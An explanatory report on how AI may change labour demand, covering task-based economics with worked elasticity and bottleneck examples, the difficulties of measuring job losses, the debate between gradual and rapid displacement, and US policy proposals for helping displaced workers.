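# AI and Employment: What to Measure and How to Help Workers Through the Transition

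## How AI changes the demand for labour

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people otherwise do by thinking, such as reading, writing, spotting patterns and making decisions. Its effect on employment became a wide public concern after late 2022, when chatbots made large language models, the kind of AI that works with text, available to anyone with an internet connection. Employers use these systems to draft documents, write software and answer customers. Economists disagree about how many jobs will disappear or appear and how quickly, and governments have to decide how to help workers before economists agree. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a call from sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers to prepare for the change. Fortune (2026) described their statement as a demand for "the infrastructure to see clearly", from people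 who admitted that they could not yet do so. Most of the data and laws in the debate are American, because American sources document the debate best.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Research on AI and work usually starts from the task rather than the job. *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (Chanoi, 2026), a guide from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, uses the example of a receptionist who greets visitors, transcribes and proofreads. Grammar software may do all of the proofreading and voice-to-text software may speed up the transcription, but neither can greet visitors. The effect on the receptionist depends on which tasks are left and how much of them the employer still wants. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the idea to all work: "Every job is a bundle of tasks." It gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also talks to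 patients, consults other doctors and manages staff.

Chanoi points out that the task view, which lists a job's tasks, leaves out how those tasks affect one another. An agent on a customer helpline may learn from the easy calls how to answer the hard ones, so software that takes the easy calls could leave the agent less prepared for the hard ones.

When a machine takes over some of the tasks in a job, it can affect the demand for workers in three ways. Economists take their names for these effects from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The displacement effect lowers demand because the machine replaces people in some tasks, so the same output needs fewer workers. The productivity effect raises demand because production becomes cheaper, customers buy more, and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect raises demand by creating new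 tasks for people. *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, a review commissioned by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives everyday examples. Online booking displaced travel agents, word processors and the internet help lawyers write briefs faster, and computer networks created work for people to manage them.

Theory does not determine which effect is larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about technologies that are only slightly more cost-effective than the workers they replace, such as automated phone lines. People solve callers' problems better than voice-recognition software does, but they cost more, so the firm switches to the software. The workers lose their jobs, and the firm saves too little to create much demand for labour elsewhere.

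### A worked example

Suppose a firm employs 100 support agents to answer customers' calls for other companies. It brings in an AI system that looks up accounts and writes the notes after each call, which used to take a fifth of an agent's time. A call that took ten minutes now takes eight, so each agent handles 25% more calls. If the number of calls stays the same, the firm needs 80 agents.

The number of calls may change because answering them has become cheaper. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out the simplest version of the argument. In a competitive market, the price of a product equals the wage divided by output per worker. With the wage unchanged and output per worker up 25%, the price falls by 20%, to 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 of its old level.

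The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity customers buy rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 0, customers buy the same amount at any price. At 1, they buy more in proportion to the fall in price, so their total spending stays the same. At 2, they buy enough more that their total spending rises.

| Price elasticity of demand | Calls bought (100 before AI) | Agents needed (100 before AI) |
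|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 |

The general formula, if the elasticity is the same at every price, is:

agents needed = 100 × 1.25^(elasticity − 1)

Everything therefore turns on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. (Multiplying the 20% price cut by the elasticity looks like a quicker route, but it gives 96 and 112 agents instead of 100 and 125. Elasticity describes small changes. A 20% cut is a long run of small ones, each of which acts on a quantity that the earlier ones have already raised.)

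Bessen also explains why elasticity should change over time. People will pay a great deal for their first set of clothes, but they buy cloth for curtains only once it is cheap. A price cut brings in many new buyers while a product is expensive and many needs are unmet, but very few once most needs are met. The same may be true of helplines. A company that answers the phone only in office hours might pay for nights and weekends at a lower price, but a company whose customers already get an instant answer has little more to buy. The same improvement in technology can therefore add jobs in a young industry and remove them in a mature one.

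The example assumes that customers receive the whole saving, which makes it more favourable to workers than many real cases would be. If the firm keeps its old price and takes the gain as profit, it needs 80 agents whatever the elasticity. If wages are only half of its costs and its other costs do not change, the price falls by 10%, and the elasticity has to be about 2.1 for all 100 agents to keep their jobs. The calculation best describes a whole industry, because a single firm that cuts its price may win calls from its rivals and so keep its own agents at the expense of agents elsewhere.

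It also leaves out effects outside the industry. At an elasticity of 0, customers spend a fifth less on support and can spend the savings on other things, which pays for work elsewhere, possibly in another town and another trade. New tasks also change the count. If the firm needs five people to check the AI system's notes, it employs 85 people instead of 80, but those five may not be former agents. New kinds of work do emerge. Autor and Thompson observe that US statistical agencies did not recognise the job of web designer before 1990 or data scientist before 2018. But they add that the benefits typically go to different people from those whose skills have lost their value.

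AI can change pay and the number of jobs in different ways. Autor and Thompson divide a job's tasks into expert ones, which take specialised training, and inexpert ones, which most workers could already do. If AI handles password resets and leaves billing disputes to customer-support agents, the firm needs experienced people, fewer applicants qualify, and wages tend to rise. If AI gives agents line-by-line instructions for settling disputes, far more people can do the job and wages tend to fall, even where employment grows. Two firms could therefore report the same 25% gain in output per agent while wages rise at one and fall at the other.

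### Hires, separations, stocks and flows

The firm can go from 100 agents to 80 without laying anybody off if it doesn't replace everyone who leaves. The 100 agents on the payroll on 12 May are a stock, which is a quantity at one moment. The 30 agents who leave over a year are a flow, which is a quantity over a period.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the agency's monthly survey of job openings and turnover, gives the standard American definitions of the flows into and out of jobs. Hires are all additions to a payroll, so a firm that recruits three agents in May and recalls a fourth from a month-long layoff has made four hires. Separations are all departures, including quits, layoffs, dismissals, retirements and deaths. Hires minus separations gives the change in employment.

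Suppose 30 of the 100 agents leave in an ordinary year and the firm normally replaces them all. If it hires only ten, it finishes the year with 80 agents and no layoffs. The 20 people it would otherwise have hired lose out, and most of them will never know they missed out. People looking for a first job depend most on hiring, and in August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported a widening employment gap for young workers, though it found no widespread displacement.

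Measured job losses also depend on which firm's payroll is examined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* counts contractors as employees of the firm that pays them, wherever they work. If a bank has outsourced its calls and the outside firm cuts its agents, the bank's own employment will show no change.

### Exposure, adoption and the data behind them

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Support agents are exposed if a chatbot could answer half their calls, even if no employer has bought one. Adoption is actual use, which in this example begins when an employer starts using the chatbot to answer calls.

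Exposure scores are less reliable than they look, and they do not all measure the same thing. Researchers usually build them from O*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks and skills, by judging which of those AI could affect. Chanoi lists several scores for computer programmers. The economist Michael Webb gives programmers 94, because they have more tasks that AI could automate than 94% of the occupations in his sample. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues give them 0.9, the share of their tasks that a large language model could shorten by at least half. Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, give them 0.061, because 6.1% of queries to the company's chatbot, Claude, relate to programmers' tasks.

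Handa's figure measures use of a single product, including personal use. Webb's measure covers only replacement, while the other two mix tasks that AI does with tasks that AI helps a person do, so a high score on either could accompany more jobs or fewer. Researchers still combine exposure scores with data on who works in each occupation and where, as Brookings describes, to anticipate which places and groups AI might affect. Any ambiguity in the scores carries over into the results.

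AI adoption rates also depend on whether they count firms or workers. If 10% of firms use AI and those firms employ half of all workers, the adoption rate is 10% by firm and 50% by worker, though some of those workers may never use AI themselves.

Survey data are answers to questions asked to produce statistics, such as a business's reply when the Census Bureau asks whether it uses AI. Administrative data begin as records for some other purpose. The Census Bureau's *Combining Data* explains that they are called administrative because agencies keep them to administer programmes and provide services. An example is the tax report that an employer files each quarter for unemployment insurance, which pays people a temporary income after they lose a job.

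Each source has a weakness that another lacks. Surveys can include direct questions about AI, but they cover only the firms that choose to answer. Tax reports cover almost every employer, but they don't record AI use, and turning them into statistics takes time. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a near-complete count of US jobs, has a lag of about six months, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). Records from payroll companies such as ADP are also administrative data and are much more current, but these companies' clients may not be typical of all employers.

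None of these sources alone can show what effect AI had. Measuring that effect requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same workers or firms without AI. Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it from comparison groups, as the Inter-American Development Bank notes in its definition of the term. If the support firm goes from 100 agents to 80 while similar firms without AI go from 100 to 90, the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 10 jobs, not 20.

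Firms that buy AI are hard to compare with similar firms that don't, because the buyers may already have been expanding, or been in trouble and looking for savings. Timing makes the problem worse. Chanoi points out that generative AI, which produces text and images, spread in the same years as remote work, high interest rates and increased outsourcing, each of which could change employment on its own.

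### Why measurement and policy belong together

When a government learns of job losses late, its help also comes late. The MIT Press Reader's *America's Workforce Desperately Needs a Data Overhaul* argues that this happened when the United States overlooked what the loss of manufacturing jobs was doing to rural areas and did not enact policies that could have reduced the harm. The six-month delay in the fullest job count can delay help in the same way. If 20 support agents lose their jobs in January, that count will not show it until the second half of the year, by which time some of them will have spent their savings or taken whatever work they could find.

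Help can also easily go to the wrong people. At the support firm, a programme that retrains everyone in an exposed occupation would enrol all 100 agents, including experienced ones whose pay is about to rise because AI now handles the simple calls. Autor and Thompson warn against this mistake. A programme for laid-off workers would help no one in a year when the firm cuts 20 jobs by not hiring, because no one would have been laid off.

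A third design would pay only those who lost their jobs because of AI. Someone would then have to decide whether each worker would have kept their job without AI, which researchers can estimate only for groups. Cause-neutral support, which helps anyone who loses work, avoids that decision but still requires prompt records of who has lost a job and how much income they lost.

Better records take time to build, and workers may need help before those records exist. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends that governments improve data collection and, in the meantime, design and pilot policies such as wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

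## The case that change will be gradual

The faster AI changes people's jobs, the less time governments have to build better records and try out new policies. The best-known argument that change will be slow comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post on their argument, quotes them as expecting large economic effects "on the timescale of decades". The Carnegie Endowment groups them with Acemoglu as "the patient", who think AI is more than ten years from doing many work tasks reliably. Their reasons are that AI is brittle, handles unusual cases badly and learns poorly from the situation it is working in, and that organisations are slow to change.

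Much of the argument for gradual change concerns what happens after a model works, so it does not depend on new models being disappointing. Some readers came to accept the view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might have misunderstood it.

### From a working model to a changed workplace

In his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products that use it, and the spread of those products. In programming, the large language model was the invention and the AI code editor was a product. Programmers then had to adopt the editor and change how they worked. An employer can't tell from a model's test scores whether a product built on it will be useful.

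Before AI can look up callers' accounts, the customer-support firm has to connect the AI to its clients' databases, agree with each client on who pays for a wrong refund, and decide what supervisors should check. A better model may help with connecting to the databases, but it does little to help the firm and its clients agree on who pays.

Electricity is the usual precedent for gradual change. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882. Yet the economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required, which often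 meant a new building.

Telephone exchanges took even longer. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s and finished in the 1970s. The change was gradual for the country but sudden in each city, and it left some operators worse off. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), found that when a city's exchange went automatic, the number of young women working there as operators fell at once by 50% to 80%. Younger women found other kinds of work, but ten years later the former operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be out of work or in lower-paid jobs.

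AI use so far looks more like the early years of these cases than the late ones. EconoTimes (2026), a business news site, cites surveys in which 40% to 45% of American workers used generative AI, but it assisted with only 5% to 6% of work hours.

### A job of ten tasks

Even when AI does most of a job, the tasks left to people can become more valuable, because they limit how much gets done. Suppose an analyst spends a 40-hour week on each market report, which consists of ten four-hour tasks. AI takes over seven of the tasks and does them instantly. The other three still take 12 hours, so the analyst can finish about 3.3 reports a week. Making the AI faster would not raise that number, so the analyst's own speed now limits output. If the analyst saves an hour on each report, output rises by 9%, compared with less than 3% before AI.

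In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) base the argument on quality instead of speed. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Michael Kremer used it in 1993 for production in which every step has to go well for the product to have value. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, and workers divide a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines have not taken over.

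Suppose the analyst gets each of a report's ten tasks right 90% of the time, and the report is useful only if all ten are right. If mistakes are independent, 35% of reports are useful (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). AI then takes over seven of the tasks, and at first does them no better than the analyst did. The analyst still writes one report a week, but spends 13 hours instead of four on each remaining task and gets each right 97% of the time.

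| | Seven tasks right | Other three right | Useful reports | Gain from one more point of accuracy on one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst does all ten | 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.39 points |
| AI does seven | 90% | 97% | 44% | 0.45 points |
| AI improves | 99% | 97% | 85% | 0.88 points |

The last column more than doubles, so the employer has more reason to pay for a good analyst. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, and that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, because the scores add up tasks as if they were independent.

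This argument is about the value of an analyst's time and doesn't establish how many analysts will have jobs. If each analyst can write 3.3 reports a week and customers want no more reports than before, a firm with 100 analysts needs only about 30. By the formula in the previous section, the firm keeps all 100 only if the price elasticity of demand is at least 1.

The bottleneck also lasts only while some tasks still need a person. If AI takes over an eighth task, the analyst can finish five reports a week, and if it takes over a ninth, ten. When it takes over the tenth, the analyst has no work left. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which automation keeps advancing until machines do all the production, even though the tasks complement one another. Gains may also come in jumps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), they arrive only once AI is good enough to do a run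 of neighbouring tasks. *Workflows and Automation* shows that automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group may add almost nothing to output, while automating the rest adds much more. We would therefore expect a few years of little change at the start of either a sudden or a gradual transition.

### What follows for policy

People who expect gradual change mostly want governments to repair existing statistics, support and training. A Senate subcommittee heard this case on 29 July 2026. According to *Sen. Banks Examines How AI is Reshaping America's Workforce* (2026), a summary from the office of the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Jim Banks, witnesses testified that AI was changing tasks more than it was replacing workers, but that entry-level hiring needed watching.

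The economist Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the senators that the evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI. Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, also reported that some work may be leaving firms without disappearing. From early 2024 to early 2026, applications to start businesses that seemed unlikely to hire anyone rose 26.8% in sectors exposed to AI and fell 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade. The share of management analysts who were self-employed and working alone rose from 5.6% in 2022–2023 to 7.0% in early 2026. Palagashvili warned that these figures do not show that AI caused the changes. Payroll data alone would miss the new freelancers, and household surveys do not show whether they saw an opportunity or failed to find a job.

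Palagashvili therefore asked Congress to link firms' survey answers about AI to records of hiring and pay, to add occupations to wage records, and to promptly publish a count of one-person businesses. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Banks and the Democrat John Hickenlooper are promoting, would do part of this. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes the bill's new survey questions and its research hub in the Labor Department.

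Palagashvili's other proposals concern benefits and training. Ten states let a company pay into an independent worker's benefits account without making the worker an employee, and Palagashvili wants a federal version of that rule. A business can deduct the full cost of a machine immediately, but the tax break for training is capped at $5,250 per employee and often excludes training for a new role.

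*Written Testimony of Justin Heck, Opportunity@Work* (Heck, 2026) gives a reason to worry even if change is slow. It draws on an analysis, by a non-profit that studies workers without degrees, of 130 million job moves. These workers often climb through stepping-stone jobs. A cashier becomes a customer service representative, learns to calm angry callers, and later qualifies as a human resources assistant. If AI takes the calls and the representative only supervises it, the job still counts toward total employment, but the worker may learn too little to move up. Heck pointed out that the worker may not find this out for years.

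The fullest programme of this kind comes from a task force that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness, set up with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's chips run much of the world's AI, so it gains from wide adoption and has an interest in the subsidised access to AI that the task force recommends. The four co-chairs include two senators, the Republican Mike Rounds and the Democrat Mark Warner (SCSP, 2026).

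SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the task force's final report, appeared in December 2026 with 19 recommendations. One would create a data partnership run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Three would widen access to AI, for instance through rural libraries, and six would change education, such as by making paid work part of a degree. The other nine are about helping workers adapt and sharing the gains. According to EconoTimes, they include paid residencies for beginners, changes to unemployment insurance, special assistance for workers affected by AI, training accounts that move with the worker, and help with relocation. They also include an AI Prosperity Fund, for which the task force names possible sources of money but no amount.

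The task force is less confident than the Senate witnesses that change will be gradual. It calls the path unclear and ideally wants its policies designed or in place within 12 to 24 months. It would also set labour-market thresholds in advance and expand support when the figures cross them. This is a sensible precaution, since it requires little spending if nothing happens and saves months of argument if something does. But much depends on what the thresholds measure. One based on unemployment would miss the stepping-stone jobs that Heck described, and one based on the six-month-old jobs count would trigger support late.

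### Leaving it to the market

Phil Gramm, a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* (2026) that governments should do less. They think large new support programmes would keep people out of work, while economic growth and the American habit of changing jobs would get them back into work. Their four kinds of evidence vary a good deal in quality.

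Gramm and Solon begin with turnover. Since 2000, about 5.1 million Americans a month have left or lost a job, and they count more than 5.2 million new jobs a month. These appear to be the monthly totals for separations and hires, which include people who quit and the people who replace them. They show that Americans change jobs often, but provide little evidence about what happens to someone whose whole occupation is shrinking. Edwards, in *Is AI coming for your job?*, notes that half of unemployed workers find a new job within three months. This supports the argument for that half, but Edwards adds that the United States has no programme for the long-term unemployed.

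Trade Adjustment Assistance, which from 1962 gave income support and training to workers who lost jobs to imports, is better evidence for their side. Gramm and Solon cite government studies in which participants went back to work later than other displaced workers and earned no more. But people in training go back to work later, and those who enrol may have had worse prospects to begin with. Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study, which compared workers whose cases went to lenient and strict investigators, found sizeable earnings gains. Equitable Growth (2026) draws a different lesson, that future adjustment programmes should be large enough for the disruption and pay people quickly without complicated approvals.

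Gramm and Solon cite a 1988 study by Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer, which found that each extra week of unemployment benefits kept a worker unemployed for up to one extra day. At that rate, 13 more weeks of benefits would add at most about 13 days. That is a real drawback, but far smaller than the one Gramm and Solon warn of, that expanded programmes could idle tens of millions of people.

Gramm and Solon's weakest evidence is about the War on Poverty, the anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s. They report that labour-force participation among able-bodied people in the poorest fifth fell from 68% in 1967 to 36%, and they blame welfare. But not working is one of the main reasons households are in the poorest fifth. As two-earner households became common, fewer households with a worker would have stayed in that group, whatever happened to welfare. Denmark also doesn't fit their account well.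 Workshift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers* puts spending on unemployment insurance and job training at 3% of national income in Denmark and 0.3% in the United States, yet a larger share of working-age Danes have jobs. Danish benefits come with strict job-search rules, so the comparison does support Gramm and Solon's wish for work requirements.

They instead propose a national AI system that would assess unemployed people, train them and match them to vacancies, with a work requirement. They cite no trial of such a system. Their evidence is a good reason to design support carefully, but it does little to justify having none ready.

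### Whether AI is too fast for the precedents

The main objection to the gradual view is that AI is improving far faster than electricity or the telephone did. The International Youth Foundation's *Meeting the AI Workforce Challenge* (2025) contrasts economists, who note that earlier technologies took decades to spread, with technologists such as the head of Anthropic, who predicted in early 2025 that AI could surpass people at nearly all tasks by 2027. Offices can also get AI over the internet connection they already have. And AI can help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a client's database, which electric motors could not do when factories were redesigned around them.

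Those who expect gradual change reply that its pace depends on how quickly employers adopt AI, not on how quickly laboratories improve it. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses a note in which the trading firm Citadel Securities argues that AI may speed up its own improvement without speeding up its use in the economy. In 2025 Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reported that the American labour market had changed at about its historical pace since ChatGPT appeared. This finding gives the argument some support, but models have become much more capable since then.

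The argument for gradual change is most convincing where laws, licensing or the need for clients' consent slow the adoption of AI, as in hospitals and banks. It is less convincing where new companies can start with AI and have no old routines to change. If three people with AI can sell market reports more cheaply than a firm of 100 analysts, the old firm's slowness to reorganise would do little to delay the change.

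### What would count against the view

A rapid increase in AI use would weaken the case for gradual change much more than a more capable model would, because the case already allows for better models. If AI went from assisting with about 5% of work hours to, say, a third within two or three years, the comparison with electric motors would be hard to defend.

Employment at firms that use AI is another test of whether change is gradual. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that employment changes at Danish firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. There would be strong evidence against gradual change if firms using AI began to shrink across many industries while similar firms without it did not, or if small new companies took large amounts of business from established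 employers.

If the bottleneck argument is right, people who are good at the tasks AI cannot do should earn more as AI takes over the other tasks in their jobs. If output rises in partly automated jobs while both pay and employment fall for experienced staff, the remaining tasks are not protecting those workers.

The main test of Gramm and Solon's view is how long displaced workers take to find another job and how much it pays. If the wait lengthens or the pay drops sharply while the economy is growing, workers are not moving to new jobs as Gramm and Solon expect. A recession would also lengthen the wait, so one bad year would be weak evidence against their view.

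## The case that AI may replace workers quickly

On 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known warning that AI could remove office jobs faster than workers can adapt. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in "the next one to five years", or between May 2026 and May 2030. He thought high unemployment could accompany fast economic growth. The Decoder quotes him imagining a future in which the economy grows by 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job.

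Amodei went further in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace less skilled work first and then more skilled work, perhaps leaving a lasting underclass. Fortune (2026) reports that his framing had changed considerably since his original warning and was softer by May 2026.

The argument depends on AI being general. A telephone operator displaced by the automatic switch could become a typist because the switch could not type. If AI can also do the work that displaced workers would move into, they lose the usual option of changing occupations.

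### When wages rise and when they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) worked out how the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect pay. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can.

They first break work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in O*NET. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, making sense of a student's question and noticing a puzzled face. They then rank these pieces by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers ranks low, while walking over rough ground ranks high even though people find it easy.

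At any moment, machines can do every task up to some point in the ranking, and only people can do the rest. Korinek and Suh call this point the frontier of automation, and it moves up as computing improves. In their model, new occupations don't protect workers from automation, because each is a new mixture of old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, writes instructions for AI, but the job still consists of reading, writing and judging results. Acemoglu and Restrepo are more hopeful because they expect new tasks to keep restoring some of the demand for workers.

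Production needs all the tasks, and more of one makes up poorly for less of another. People therefore earn well while their labour is the scarce ingredient. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machinery and L the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same work on a task that both can do. Each machine task then gets K/Φ units of machinery, and each human task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. Labour is scarce, and earns more than machinery, as long as the first number is larger:

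K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

Suppose there are nine units of machinery for each unit of labour. The condition holds until machines can do 90% of tasks, because 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. To see what happens to pay on the way there, take Korinek and Suh's equations with one unit of labour and their value of 0.5 for how easily one task substitutes for another:

output = 1 ÷ (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)

wage = (output × (1 − Φ))²

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output with 9 units of machinery | Wage with 9 units | Wage with 27 units |
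|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With nine units of machinery, wages quadruple by the time machines can do 60% of tasks. This is the bottleneck effect that Gans and Goldfarb describe. But wages peak at about 68%, and by 90% workers have lost the whole gain, even though output is at its highest. Wages fall because everyone whom machines have displaced from other tasks competes for the remaining tenth. In the earlier example of the analyst, by contrast, the remaining tasks kept their value until AI took over the last one.

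The last column shows why investment matters so much. If the economy has three times as much machinery when automation reaches 90%, the wage is 6.3 instead of 1. But once machines can do everything, more machinery no longer raises the wage.

Wages can also fall abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's cases, with ten units of machinery and tasks that are harder to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%. Workers would be earning more than ever just before the drop, so rising pay would be poor evidence that they were safe.

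### The race between automation and investment

Automation makes machinery more profitable, so investors build more of it. Korinek and Suh therefore describe the future of wages as a race between automation and the growth of capital. Suppose some tasks always remain that only people can do, but their share of all tasks shrinks by a steady percentage each year. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital eventually grows by 18% a year, and the outcome depends on how fast the human share shrinks:

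- Below 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down.
- Above 18%, automation outruns investment and wages collapse.

These thresholds depend heavily on the 18%, which is about nine times the growth rate in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. If capital could grow only 6% a year, wages would collapse once the human share shrank more than 6% a year.

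Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In business as usual, the share of tasks done by humans shrinks by 1% a year, and output and wages grow by roughly 2% a year. In the slower of two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years, and wages rise slightly before they collapse. In the faster one, machines can do every task after five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up, so workers would need help for most of a decade but not permanently.

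The five- and 20-year figures come from an estimate Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made in May 2023, so they are assumptions of the model rather than findings.

### From wages to unemployment

Nobody is unemployed in Korinek and Suh's model, because wages fall until employers want to hire everyone. Real employers are slow to cut pay, so some workers would lose their jobs instead. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adds slow pay cuts to a newer model of the American economy up to 2030. The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, and everyone else. When AI displaces cognitive workers, most have to look for jobs in the other group, and changing occupations takes time, as it would for a software engineer who wants to become an electrician.

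They describe three scenarios, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the main figures:

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | Little changed | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, and only the lower end of that range. Korinek, who now works at Anthropic, and his colleagues do not assign probabilities to the three scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario.

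The averages combine losses for cognitive workers with gains for other workers. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Wages in other occupations are 34% higher, because the model includes no advances in robotics. Labour's share of national income still falls from 60% to 45%.

Some of the model's other simplifications probably make the results too mild. It assumes that a displaced manager who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage at once, and that no one else loses a job when unemployed people spend less. But the model also leaves out improvements in machines at tasks they already did before 2024, which could help to sustain labour's share.

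### How fast AI is improving

The extreme scenario requires AI to do far more work by 2030 than it does now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on whether AI is improving that quickly. It measures the work OpenAI's researchers hand to coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

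Doubling in seven months is fast, but OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understate it if they began delegating harder ones. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of new models to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Someone still has to find and fix the failures, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that humans remain central to AI development.

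An AI laboratory is also about the easiest place to adopt AI, because its staff know the tools well and don't need a client's permission to use them. The figures are therefore a better guide to AI's capabilities than to how a bank will use it next year. Still, in answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents, which suggests that people who use AI all day think it could replace many of their colleagues.

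In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. He had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

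The forecasters who were wrong by decades about mathematics were roughly right about the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. Most people on Todd's forecasting panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

Todd found that company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Amodei's forecast slipped in the same proportion, its outer limit would move from five years to 15. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast timeline, has also been slightly too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They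 raised the estimate to about 75% in July, which is still very fast because the scenario's pace was extremely fast.

### Why people might keep their work

Many economists would answer Amodei with comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because the lawyer's time is worth more in court. Similarly, people could keep the work that AI is able to do if AI is worth more when used elsewhere. This is a good argument that there will be work, but it doesn't settle what the work will pay. If an employer can spend $2 on a machine to do the typing a typist does in an hour, few employers will pay a typist much more than that. Korinek and Suh's workers are in this position after the collapse, when they all have jobs but earn no more than it would cost to have machines do the same work.

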